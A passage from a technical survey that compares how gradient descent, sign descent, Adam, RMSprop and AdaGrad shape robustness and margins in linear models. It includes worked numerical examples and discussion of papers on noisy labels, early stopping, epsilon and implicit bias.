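GD leaves the weights on unused frequencies at their starting values, so its starting point limits how robust its solution can be. With many unused frequencies, these weights add up. If 1,000 of them start with a standard deviation of 0.1, they add about 10 to the squared length of the weight vector. Starting from zero removes this problem for GD but not for sign descent, which puts weight on the unused frequency during training.

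### Sign descent by hand

The gradients of the three pixel weights are

left: A + B, middle: A, right: A − B

with A = 0.01 (w₀ − 5)/√3 and B = 0.0025 (w₁ − 10)/√2. Sign descent adds 0.01 to a pixel weight if its gradient is negative and subtracts 0.01 if it is positive. At the start A = −0.0288 and B = −0.0177, so the pixel gradients are −0.0465, −0.0288 and −0.0111.

All three are negative, so all three pixel weights rise by the same amount. The brightness weight therefore grows by 0.0173 per step, while the slope and alternation weights don't change. The size of A shrinks by 0.0001 per step and drops below the size of B after 112 steps.

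At that point the gradient of the right pixel turns positive. The left and middle weights keep rising by 0.01 per step, but the right one now falls by 0.01. Each step therefore raises the brightness weight by 0.0058 and the slope weight by 0.0141, and lowers the alternation weight by 0.0082. A still shrinks faster than B (0.000033 per step versus 0.000025), so the gradient signs stay the same for 529 steps, during which the alternation weight falls by 4.32.

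Then the brightness weight reaches 5 and starts oscillating around it. The middle pixel's gradient changes sign at every step, and the alternation weight moves up and down by 0.0082 with no net change. The slope weight takes another 178 steps to reach its target.

| Steps so far | Pixel gradients since the previous row (left, middle, right) | Brightness weight | Slope weight | Alternation weight |
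|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 112 | negative, negative, negative | 1.95 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 641 | negative, negative, positive | 5.00 | 7.47 | −4.30 |
| 819 | negative, changing, positive | 5.00 | 9.99 | −4.30 |

The clean loss has fallen from 0.25 to roughly a millionth. The squared length of the weights is about 143.5, compared with 125 for GD, so the worst-case loss is 1.15 times as high. Ma and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.146 in their simulation, which estimated each gradient from 1,000 new inputs, whereas the trace uses the exact average.

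More training doesn't correct the alternation weight, because the loss does not depend on it. A smaller learning rate doesn't correct it either, because halving the rate halves every step but doubles the number of steps, so the weight drifts equally far.

### Why the weight leaves the plane

The gradient of a linear model is a weighted sum of inputs, so here it lies in the plane of the data, where the middle entry is the average of its neighbours. For example, when the signs change after 112 steps, the pixel gradients are (−0.0353, −0.0176, 0.0001). Their signs are (−1, −1, 1), and the average of −1 and 1 is 0, not −1, so the step points out of the plane. Sign descent moves the left and right weights by the same amount, even though the right pixel's gradient is hundreds of times smaller.

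The only vectors with entries of 1 or −1 that lie in the plane are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). The other sign steps that occur in this problem point out of the plane at an angle of 28 degrees. Steps with opposite signs can cancel, and they do once the brightness weight starts hopping, but during the 529 steps before that they all point to the same side of the plane.

GD ends with pixel weights of about (9.97, 2.87, −4.18) and sign descent with (8.20, 6.40, −5.93). For the input (0.093, 0.058, 0.022), which lies in the plane, both models correctly output 1.00. Adding the alternating pattern (0.041, −0.082, 0.041), which has length 0.1, changes the GD model's output by 0.002 but lowers the sign descent model's output to 0.57.

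The effect depends on the axes in which the weights are written. Suppose we first convert each input to amounts of brightness, slope and alternation, then train one weight for each. The alternation input is always zero, so its weight has zero gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so that weight stays at 0.02. The brightness weight reaches its target after 499 steps and the slope weight after 1,001, and sign descent ends within a step of GD's solution. Adam and RMSprop would also leave the alternation weight unchanged, because its update is zero divided by ε. This requires the alternation input to have exactly zero variance, since sign descent takes full steps on any nonzero gradient, however small.

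The drift arises because the inputs lie in a plane that is tilted relative to the pixel axes, and frequencies as such are not essential. Ma and colleagues note in their appendix that shuffling the pixels destroys the frequency pattern but leaves the inputs in a plane. Sign descent treats all pixels alike, so the drift would be the same after shuffling.

The same appendix adds the lengths of the true weights and the drift to get the total length, which would give 11.2 + 4.3 = 15.5. The two are perpendicular, so the total length is actually √(125 + 18.5), or about 12.0.

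### How far the weight can drift

For general covariances, sign descent has no closed-form solution like GD's. For three frequencies, Ma and colleagues list all 27 combinations of signs that A, A + B and A − B could have. Only 13 can actually occur, and they work out the update for each. They assume that the weights start near zero and that the slope variance λ₁ is less than a third of the brightness variance λ₀. With w₀\* and w₁\* for the true brightness and slope weights, the drift of the alternation weight is then

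√2 |w₀\*| if A is smaller than B in size at the start

√3 (λ₁/λ₀) |w₁\*| if A is larger than B in size at the start

In the worked example A is larger, and the formula gives √3 × 0.25 × 10 = 4.33, close to the 4.32 in the trace. The paper gives each drift only to within a factor of two, because the alternation weight moves half as far in a step where A and B have exactly equal size. Such ties almost never happen from a random starting point, so the upper end of the range applies.

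Dividing the squared lengths gives the ratio of the worst-case losses of sign descent and GD:

1 + 2 w₀\*² / (w₀\*² + w₁\*²) if A is smaller at the start

1 + 3 (λ₁/λ₀)² w₁\*² / (w₀\*² + w₁\*²) if A is larger

Equation 29 in the main text has w₀\* in the numerator of both lines. The appendix has w₁\* in the second line, which must be correct because the drift there is proportional to w₁\*. Ma and colleagues also use the appendix version for their example, where they predict a ratio between 1.04 and 1.15. The main-text version would give at most 1.04, well below the simulated 1.146.

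The formulas also limit how large the effect can be in three dimensions. The drift involves both A and B, so it is large only if both true weights are large enough. The ratio never exceeds 9/7 (about 1.29), including when the slope variance is more than a third of the brightness variance. The weight vector is therefore at most 13% longer than GD's, and random noise disturbs the output at most 13% more. The gap between the SGD and Adam networks on Imagenette is much larger.

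Adding more pixels does not necessarily widen the gap. Suppose that all inputs are multiples of a single pattern v over d pixels. Starting from zero, GD ends with weights proportional to v, while sign descent ends with weights of equal size on every pixel. The ratio of their squared lengths is

d ‖v‖² / (Σ |vⱼ|)²

If v is a cosine wave over many pixels, the ratio is about π²/8 = 1.23, however many unused directions there are. If v is 1 in one pixel and 0.001 in 9,999 others, the ratio is about 83. Sign descent does poorly when a few coordinates are strong and many are weak, as in Wilson and colleagues' counterexample.

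### Is GD always more robust?

Ma and colleagues conclude in the paper that GD's linear model is "always more robust" than the one from sign descent. Their conference slides and *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024), a blog post about the work, also give a ratio that is always greater than 1. These claims are too strong because the derivation drops the starting value of the alternation weight, assuming it is small compared with the true weights. Without that assumption, the ranking can reverse.

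In the worked example, the alternation weight drifts by −4.32 wherever it starts. If it started at 4 instead of 0.02, GD would leave it there and end with a squared length of 141, while sign descent would move it to −0.32 and end with 125.1. Sign descent gives the more robust model whenever the starting value is above 2.16, but only because the drift happens to bring the weight closer to zero. The drift is zero if the true slope weight is zero and the model starts at zero, because B then stays at zero and all pixel weights move together. In that case the two methods reach the same solution.

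The claim holds for L2 attacks in any number of dimensions if the weights start at exactly zero, because GD then reaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. With the small random starting weights that practitioners normally use, it should also hold in most cases, provided the drift is large compared with those weights.

Which model is more robust depends on how one measures the size of an attack. With the two sets of pixel weights above, sign descent's model is also less robust than GD's under an L-infinity budget, because its absolute weights sum to 20.5 and GD's sum to 17.0. But if the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, the best attack changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight. That weight is 8.20 for sign descent and 9.97 for GD, so sign descent's model is more robust under this budget.

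*Robust Linear Regression* finds a similar dependence in a more general analysis of GD. With early stopping, GD is within a constant factor of optimal robustness to L2 attacks. Under Mahalanobis attacks, where a change of the same size uses more of the attack budget in some directions than in others, it can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

### From sign descent to Adam and RMSprop

Ma and colleagues ran Adam and RMSprop on the same three-pixel problem, with the same starting weights and learning rate. Adam's errors in the brightness and slope weights closely follow those of sign descent. Its alternation weight also drifts until the brightness weight begins to oscillate, and then stays off target. All methods reach a clean loss near zero, but Adam and RMSprop end with a higher worst-case loss than GD.

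This agreement is expected because the gradients here are steady. With 1,000 inputs per step, the sampling noise at the start is only about 5% of the gradient for the left and middle pixels and 14% for the right one, and Adam takes almost full steps when the noise is that low. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which both Adam and RMSprop become sign descent in the limit of very small steps. Neural networks usually train on much smaller batches, and the noise in their gradients can be far larger than the gradients.

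Ma and colleagues acknowledge that using sign descent in place of Adam and RMSprop is a limitation. Another is the linear model, since a single weight vector cannot represent how the layers of a deep network interact. They suggest narrowing this gap with neural tangent kernels, which approximate a wide network by a linear model. They also consider only the ordinary training loss, leaving open how the optimizers would compare under objectives designed for robustness.

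## Regression with noisy labels and directions of small variance

In the three-frequency problem, the inputs had no variance along the alternation wave, so its weight could take any value. In real data, the variance along a weak direction is usually small but positive, so the training data do determine the weight, but poorly when the labels contain random errors. Least squares then puts large, essentially random weights on the weak directions, which adds little error on clean inputs.

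### Weight error and clean error

Take a feature x with mean zero and standard deviation v (a different v from Adam's running average). The label is w\*x plus a random error with standard deviation s. With n examples, the least-squares weight is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = w\* + Σ xᵢeᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

where eᵢ is the label error of example i. The last term averages zero and has variance s²/Σxᵢ², and Σxᵢ² is about nv². The typical error of the fitted weight is therefore

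s / (v√n)

On a new clean input this error gets multiplied by x, so the average squared error it adds to the output is

v² × s²/(v²n) = s²/n

The v cancels. If there are several uncorrelated features, each one adds the same s²/n, whether it is strong or weak.

With n = 1,000 and s = 0.1, a strong feature (v = 1) and a weak one (v = 0.001) compare as follows.

| | v = 1 | v = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
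| Typical error of the fitted weight | 0.0032 | 3.2 |
| Added squared error on clean inputs | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Output change from the weight error when the feature shifts by 0.1 | 0.00032 | 0.32 |

Label errors correlate slightly with every feature by chance, and least squares fits that correlation. A feature a thousand times smaller needs a weight a thousand times larger to produce the same change in the output.

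Suppose the true weights are 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the weak one. On new labelled examples, a model that fits both has an average squared error of about 0.01002, and a model that leaves the weak weight at zero has 0.01001. Nearly all of this error is unpredictable label noise, and an ordinary test set would not distinguish the two models. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features raises the error to 0.02 for the model that ignores the weak feature and to 0.12 for the one that fits it. With 100 such weak features, a model that fits them all has an error of about 0.011 without the added noise and about 10 with it.

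Leaving the weak direction's weight at zero adds v²w\*² to the clean error, while fitting it adds s²/n. Fitting therefore reduces clean error only if the true weight exceeds s/(v√n), which is 3.2 in this example. Below that value, the model that ignores the feature has lower error on both clean and noisy inputs.

### Learning speed

How much of the random weight a trained model contains depends on how far training has progressed in the weak direction. With learning rate 1, GD fits the strong direction in a few steps, but in the weak direction it closes a millionth (v²) of the remaining distance per step. After 10,000 steps it has fitted about 1% of the random weight, which gives a weight of 0.03 instead of 3.2. Fitting 99% would take 4.6 million steps. Raising the learning rate hardly speeds this up, because GD becomes unstable in the strong direction above 2.

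If the two features are exactly uncorrelated in the training data, sign descent with steps of 0.001 moves the strong weight to 1 in 1,000 steps and the weak weight its full distance of 3.2 in about 3,200 steps. Sign descent therefore fits all of the noise in a third of the steps GD takes to fit 1% of it.

However, sign descent's advantage depends on how far the weight has to move. If the weak feature mattered as much to the output as the strong one, its true weight would have to be 1,000. In 10,000 steps, sign descent would then move the weight by 10, and GD would cover 1% of the distance, which is also about 10.

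These speeds for sign descent assume full-dataset gradients. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses steps that each use a single new example. One example's gradient mostly reflects its own label error, so its sign in a weak direction is almost random, and the steps largely cancel. The net speed is then proportional to v, whereas the speed of GD is proportional to v² and that of full-data sign descent doesn't depend on v. In the example, the strong direction is learned a thousand times faster than the weak one, compared with a million times faster under GD. With a step size of 0.001, fitting 1% of the weak direction takes about 1,600 single-example steps.

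Those coin tosses leave their own random weight behind. Because sign steps never shrink, the error of the model settles at a positive level, for which Xiao and colleagues give a formula. For uncorrelated features and a small learning rate, it implies that each weight ends up fluctuating around its target with a standard deviation of

√(πηs / 4v)

which is 0.009 for the strong weight and 0.28 for the weak one. Under SGD the corresponding value is √(ηs²/2) for every direction, because a weak feature also makes the gradient noise small. Sign descent removes that protection. Their analysis also explains why sign descent loses its speed advantage after a random rotation: all coordinates then have nearly the same variance.

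Batch size should affect how much noise Adam fits. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for a convolutional network, large-batch Adam does no better on test data than random guessing, while Adam with sufficiently small batches reaches near-perfect test accuracy. With small batches, dividing by the averaged gradient size keeps the learning rate steady for features that many examples share and slows the fitting of noise particular to single examples.

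### Stopping time as a hidden penalty

Since GD reaches the strong directions first, stopping it early works like a penalty on weight in the weak ones. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made this precise for GD that starts at zero and takes very small steps. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. At time t, GD has fitted a share 1 − e^(−tv²) of each direction, so the random error of a weight is

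s/(v√n) × (1 − e^(−tv²))

Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the average squared error, fits a share v²/(v² + λ) instead. With λ = 1/t, the two behave much alike. For t = 10,000 the shares are:

| Standard deviation v | GD stopped at t = 10,000 | Ridge with λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 1% |

Ali and colleagues proved that, at any stopping time t and for any set of features, the average squared distance between fitted and true weights for GD is at most 1.69 times that for ridge with λ = 1/t. They also showed that GD at time t exactly solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty, v²/(e^(tv²) − 1), on each direction. At t = 10,000 this penalty is about 0.0001 for v = 0.001 and effectively zero for v = 1. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for ordinary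 GD steps with any learning-rate schedule.

For a given t, the formula gives the largest random error where v is about 1.12/√t, and directions with smaller variance have less error. The maximum is 0.64 s√(t/n). In the example, at t = 10,000, this is a weight error of 0.2, in a direction with v = 0.011. Training 100 times longer raises the maximum tenfold, to 2.

Early stopping protects sign descent much less than it protects GD. After T steps, no weight has moved by more than ηT, but this limit is the same for strong and weak directions. If we stop at 1,000 steps, when the strong weight first reaches 1, the weak weight has also reached 1. The squared length of the weight vector is then 2, compared with 1 for GD at the same clean error.

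### Epsilon in Adam's denominator

For a steady gradient g, ignoring momentum, Adam's step is

η g / (|g| + ε)

Adam takes sign steps when gradients are much larger in magnitude than ε, and behaves like GD with learning rate η/ε when they are much smaller.

In the example, the gradients start at about 1 for the strong weight and 0.0000032 for the weak one. Both are far above the default ε of 10⁻⁸, so both weights take full steps. If we raise ε to 0.001 and keep the learning rate at 0.001, the strong weight still takes almost full steps and reaches its target after about 1,000 of them. The weak weight now moves almost exactly as it would under GD with learning rate 0.001/0.001 = 1. After 10,000 steps it has covered 1% of the distance to its target, so changing ε alone has removed nearly all of the random weight.

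The learning rate η has to grow along with ε, or training slows down in every direction. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) therefore sets the learning rate proportional to ε when deriving SGD as the large-ε limit of Adam and AdaGrad, and Choi and colleagues tuned ε and the ratio η/ε instead of ε and η. They also note that most users keep the default ε, but some well-known image classifiers used RMSprop with ε = 0.001 or ε = 1. Two networks trained with RMSprop can therefore treat weak directions very differently.

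Experiments on neural networks give only indirect support to the linear account, because they measured accuracy rather than the weight on low-variance directions. In *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020), RMSprop generalized worse as ε decreased, and training did not converge with ε = 0. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Adam's accuracy on data that differed from the training distribution moved closer to that of SGD with momentum as ε increased.

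### When fitting weak directions lowers the clean error

So far the weak directions have contained only noise. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, worked out when an optimizer that favours weak directions has the lower clean error. They compared GD with natural gradient descent (NGD) on linear regression with more features than examples, training until the model fits the data exactly. In this setting NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance matrix, which cancels the factor v², so the model learns all directions at comparable speeds.

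Gradient descent (GD) and natural gradient descent (NGD) both fit the label errors, but with different weights. GD finds the exact fit with the smallest weight norm, while NGD finds the one with the smallest mean squared output over the data distribution. Suppose there are two features with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the true output is always 0, and the only training example has input (1, 0.1) and a wrong label of 1.

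| | Weights | Average squared error on new clean inputs | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | (0.99, 0.099) | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| NGD | (0.5, 5) | 0.5 | 5.0 |

In this example, NGD halves the clean error by moving half of the mistake into the weak feature, where it rarely affects predictions on new inputs. It also makes the model five times as sensitive to input noise.

Amari and colleagues proved that this effect is general. The part of the clean error caused by label noise cannot fall below s²/(d/n − 1) for d features and n examples when both are large, and NGD reaches this minimum. Any part of the true relationship that a linear model cannot represent acts like additional label noise and also favours NGD.

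The rest of the error depends on how the true weights are distributed across directions. GD does better if they are about equally large in all directions, and NGD does better if they are concentrated in the directions where the inputs vary least. To interpolate between these cases, Amari and colleagues let the squared size of the true weights scale as v^(2r). At r = 0 all true weights are equally large, and at r = −1 every direction contributes equally to the output. GD has lower error when r is above some threshold between −1 and 0, and NGD has lower error when r is below it. The better optimizer therefore depends on a property of the task that one usually can't know beforehand.

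They then trained small two-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to imitate the outputs of another network. As they added noise to these outputs, the test error of both methods rose, but GD's rose faster. NGD also overtook GD when the imitated network had trained for longer and become harder to copy, and when its weights differed from the starting point mainly in directions with small gradients. In each case the ranking changed as the linear theory predicts.

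Early stopping can change which method does better, because the error from label noise only grows with training time. GD can do better than NGD at an early stopping point even where NGD would do better after an exact fit. A preconditioner between the two, such as one that divides by v instead of v², can also do better than both. Amari and colleagues compare this to the square root in Adam's denominator, and it is the same scaling that Xiao and colleagues derived for single-example sign descent. But the theory covers only fixed preconditioners, so it doesn't apply directly to Adam. NGD also needs the population covariance. If the covariance is estimated from the training examples alone, NGD ends at GD's solution.

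The scaling can also be chosen to suit the task. In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025), accuracy on shifted data improved when the preconditioner's exponent emphasized the variance components of features that stay reliable across datasets and suppressed the components of misleading features.

### Simple and complex features

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied a case in which GD ignores a useful feature. Their synthetic data have two informative inputs, horizontal and vertical position. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below the horizontal axis. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends and uses both inputs.

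In a two-layer network, GD provably turns all neurons towards the horizontal axis and ends with a straight boundary. Sign descent turns the neurons for the right-hand class towards the two diagonals, which gives a bent boundary closer to the best one, because it takes a full step along the gradient's vertical entry however small that entry is. Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than GD's in one setting and 0.6 points higher in a harder one.

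The differences were much larger when a simple feature was misleading at test time. In one experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues added a small coloured patch to images of handwritten digits, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and swapped the colours in the test images. A two-layer network classified 66.6% of the test images correctly when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam.

In another, each image had a digit on top that matched the label 95% of the time and, below it, a photograph of a car or truck that always matched the label. The measure was accuracy on the group of images where the network did worst.

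| Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| As trained, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| With the last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

The third row suggests that the Adam network learned more about the photographs. But its 14% accuracy is far below chance for a two-class task, so it also relied mostly on the digit.

These results are consistent with the finding by Ma and colleagues that SGD networks withstand noise better. An optimizer that equalizes its steps across directions learns weak directions faster, whether they contain a useful feature or only noise. Swapping a patch colour tests whether the network has learned the useful feature, while adding noise to every pixel tests how much weight it has put on everything else. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that a preference for simple solutions can help on data like the training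 set. Their harder features resemble low-variance directions in that the training loss gives them only weak gradients at first, but they don't strictly have low variance, since a photograph of a truck varies a great deal.

### Rare words and rare classes

Rare features are closer to the linear case. A feature that equals 1 in a fraction p of examples and 0 in the rest has variance p(1 − p), so one that occurs once in 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Language models have to learn many words this rare.

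*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that GD reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones, and that this gap is smaller with Adam and sign-based methods. They reproduced the pattern in language models, image classifiers and linear models with many rare classes. For a linear model, they proved that GD converges slowly on the rare classes when its steps are very small, while sign descent does not.

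Later experiments limit this explanation. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compared batches of 64 and 1,024 examples in language modelling. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on words of every frequency, but with small batches it learned rare words well. Rare classes alone therefore do not produce a gap between the two optimizers. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) trained small language models on simple stories with SGD, Adam and Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the update across the directions of a whole weight matrix instead of across single weights. The models trained with Muon improved fastest on both rare and frequent words, so scaling each weight separately, as Adam does, is not the only way to speed up learning in weak directions.

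Adam also doesn't remove the delay for rare groups. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) trained five image classifiers on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with AdamW, a variant of Adam with a separate penalty on the weights. Across the five networks, the minority group needed 169% to 219% extra training to reach the target accuracy at the mildest imbalance, and 220% to 465% at the strongest. These delays were comparable to those under SGD, although AdamW often reached the target for the whole dataset sooner.

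## Linear classification: which margin each optimizer maximizes

In the regression problems, training stops changing the weights once the model fits the data. The networks that lose accuracy under noise are classifiers, which usually train on a logistic loss that never reaches zero. Their weights keep growing as long as training continues, and only the direction of the weight vector settles. The optimizer helps determine that direction.

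### Why the weights grow and their direction settles

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let z = yx be the label times the input. A linear classifier labels an example correctly if its score, w·z, is positive. The data are separable if some weight vector gives every training example a positive score. The logistic loss of one example is

log(1 + e^(−w·z))

The logistic loss is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.000045 at a score of 10, and it is never exactly zero. If a weight vector separates the data, doubling it doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite weight vector minimizes the loss.

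The direction settles because the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient. Each example contributes its z multiplied by roughly e^(−w·z). If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first's multiplier is about 22,000 times as large. Late in training, GD therefore adds almost entirely multiples of the lowest-scoring examples, and the weight vector comes to consist of them.

Such a vector has the largest L2 margin, which is the lowest score divided by the Euclidean length of w. The proof uses the form w = Σ αᵢzᵢ, where every αᵢ is positive and the sum runs over the examples with the lowest score s. If another vector v of the same length gave all these examples a score above s, then w·v = Σ αᵢ(zᵢ·v) would exceed Σ αᵢs = ‖w‖², which contradicts the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The L2 margin equals the smallest L2 tolerance among the training examples.

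Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that GD with a small constant learning rate converges to this direction on separable data. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives the weights after t steps as ŵ log t plus a much smaller term, where ŵ is the shortest vector for which every example's score is at least 1. The distance between the weks' direction and its limit therefore shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t.

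### The margin that sign descent and Adam maximize

Sign descent changes each weight by at most the learning rate at each step. If the weights start at zero, none can exceed S in absolute value, where S is the sum of the learning rates so far. Let γ be the largest L-infinity margin, which is the highest value the lowest score can reach when no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. Some weight vector u achieves this margin.

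For the simpler exponential loss e^(−w·z) and very small steps, one can show that sign descent reaches γ. A move along u raises every score at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the loss at a rate of at least γ times the loss. Among all moves that change no weight by more than 1, the sign step lowers the loss fastest, so it does at least as well as u. The average loss starts at 1 and is then at most e^(−γS). With n examples, this puts the lowest score at γS − log n or higher. Dividing by the largest weight, which is at most S, gives a margin of at least

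γ − (log n)/S

and this approaches γ as S grows.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam does the same, despite its running averages, when ε = 0, the gradients come from the full dataset and β₁ ≤ β₂. The proof also requires that the learning rate shrink to zero slowly enough for its sum to diverge, and that every weight have a non-zero gradient at the start. For a learning rate proportional to t^(−a), the gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−a/2) if a is below 2/3, and as fast as t^(−(1−a)) if a is between 2/3 and 1. (The paper's introduction misprints the second rate as t^(1−a), which would grow, but the corollary gives it correctly.) With a = 1/2 the bound is t^(−1/4), which falls much faster than GD's 1/log t.

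### Which attacks each margin protects against

Suppose every example has z = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), with one strong feature and 100 weak ones. Every gradient is then a multiple of z, so GD from zero learns weights proportional to z. All entries of the gradient have the same sign, so sign descent gives all 101 weights the same value. Adam, RMSprop and AdaGrad without ε do the same, because their normalization cancels the scale of each coordinate's gradient.

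Equal weights tolerate smaller L2 and L-infinity attacks than GD's direction does. GD's direction gives a score of 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. Its length is √2, so its L2 tolerance is 2/√2 = 1.41. Its absolute weights sum to 11, so its L-infinity tolerance is 2/11 = 0.18. Equal weights of 1 give a score of 11, a length of √101 and an absolute sum of 101, so the tolerances are 11/√101 = 1.09 and 11/101 = 0.11.

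Equal weights are better against attacks with a limit on the sum of absolute changes to the input. The best such attack changes only the feature with the largest weight. GD's direction has a largest weight of 1 and a score of 2, so a total change of 2 overturns the answer. With equal weights, it takes a total change of 11.

| Weights | Tolerance, sum of absolute changes | Tolerance, L2 | Tolerance, L-infinity |
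|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to z (GD) | 2 | **1.41** | 0.18 |
| All equal (sign descent) | **11** | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Strong feature only | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Each row shows the best possible classifier against the attack in bold. The table follows from norm duality. For any norm, the dual norm of the weights w is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size 1 in that norm. An attack of size at most e in that norm can lower the score by at most e times the dual norm of the weights, so the tolerance to the attack is the score divided by that dual norm. The L2 norm is its own dual, while the L-infinity norm and the sum of absolute values are each other's duals.

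Adam maximizes the margin obtained by dividing the score by the largest absolute weight. This margin measures tolerance to attacks with a limit on the sum of absolute input changes, so maximizing it does nothing in particular for L-infinity attacks. In Adam's case, "L-infinity" refers to a limit on the weights. Khoury describes the expectation that Adam would help against L-infinity attacks, then disproves it with the private-feature construction. The best defence against these attacks is a small sum of absolute weights, which favours a few strong features. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, is one optimizer that maximizes the corresponding margin.

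The gap in L2 tolerance between GD and equal weights widens as the weak features get weaker. If they are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the tolerance is 1.005 for GD and 0.199 for equal weights. In the original example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every feature flips 0.23% of predictions for GD and 1.4% for equal weights.

GD's advantage also depends on how long it trains, because the influence of the starting weights fades slowly. Suppose the inputs have another 10,000 features that are always zero, whose weights start at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. GD never changes these weights, which together have a length of 10. After a million steps with learning rate 1, the weights on the 101 useful features have a length of only about 10.3. The L2 tolerance is then 1.01 instead of 1.41, and even after 10¹² steps it is only 1.27. This limit on GD's robustness eventually disappears,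 unlike in regression, but that can take longer than any practical training run.

### When epsilon takes over

Zhang and colleagues left out ε. *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) kept it and found that RMSprop, and Adam without momentum, maximize the L2 margin of a linear classifier, as GD does. The theorem also covers networks, provided that the loss is logistic or exponential and that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Linear classifiers have this property with L = 1. Networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and no intercepts have it with L equal to the number of layers. In a network, the theorem guarantees only that the direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin (a KKT point), and other directions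 may have a larger one.

The difference in ε reconciles the two results. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so any fixed positive ε eventually exceeds them and Adam starts to behave like GD, though how long this takes matters in practice. If ε is zero, this never happens.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out the time scales for small ε. With a learning rate proportional to t^(−a), where a is between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps become GD-like after a number of iterations on the order of

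(log 1/ε)^(1/(1−a))

At that time the classifier still has nearly the largest L-infinity margin. Getting noticeably closer to the largest L2 margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the weights have grown to a length on the order of log(1/ε) by the time of the change. Turning a vector that long requires a comparably long movement, and GD-like steps on separable data cover a distance that grows only logarithmically with the sum of the learning rates. With a = 1, the turn takes exponentially many steps.

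In the 101-feature example, Adam without its running averages, with η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, takes about 2,400 steps for its largest gradient to fall to ε. The L2 tolerance is then 1.12. It reaches 1.25 after about 4.6 million steps and 1.40 after about 10³⁹. In practice, the classifier keeps the direction that the theory without ε predicts, even though it would eventually converge to GD's. With ε = 0.001, the tolerance reaches 1.25 after only about 9,000 steps.

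Fan and Szepesvári also point out that the late turn can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on the data, long after the model has classified every training example correctly. That resembles grokking, a delayed improvement on test data that researchers have seen in some networks.

AdaGrad differs from both because its denominators never shrink. On separable data, each weight's denominator converges to its own constant. Qian and Qian proved in *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data* (2019) that AdaGrad's direction converges for a small constant step size. The limit solves a quadratic problem that depends on the data, the starting weights and the learning rate. Wang and colleagues have a version for networks, where AdaGrad minimizes a sum of squared weights, each multiplied by the final value of its denominator. In the 101-feature example, the strong feature's denominator is ten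 times as large as a weak feature's, so its squared weight is penalized ten times as heavily, and the solution again has equal weights.

Wang and colleagues conclude that RMSprop and Adam should generalize better than AdaGrad because, of the three, only they maximize the L2 margin. That argument holds only if training continues until ε dominates the denominator of the update, which rarely happens at the default ε.

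### Small batches, weight decay and Muon

Zhang and colleagues' theorem also assumes full-dataset gradients. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam without ε on one example at a time and found that it can lose its bias toward the largest L-infinity margin. Adam's denominator tracks the square of the average gradient when each step uses the full dataset, but the average of the squared gradients when each step uses one example. If the features of each example all have the same absolute value, the average of the squared gradients is the same for every weight, so the denominator scales all the weights' updates equally. They proved that single-example Adam converges to the largest L2 margin on such data, given a suitably shrinking learning rate and a loss that goes to zero.

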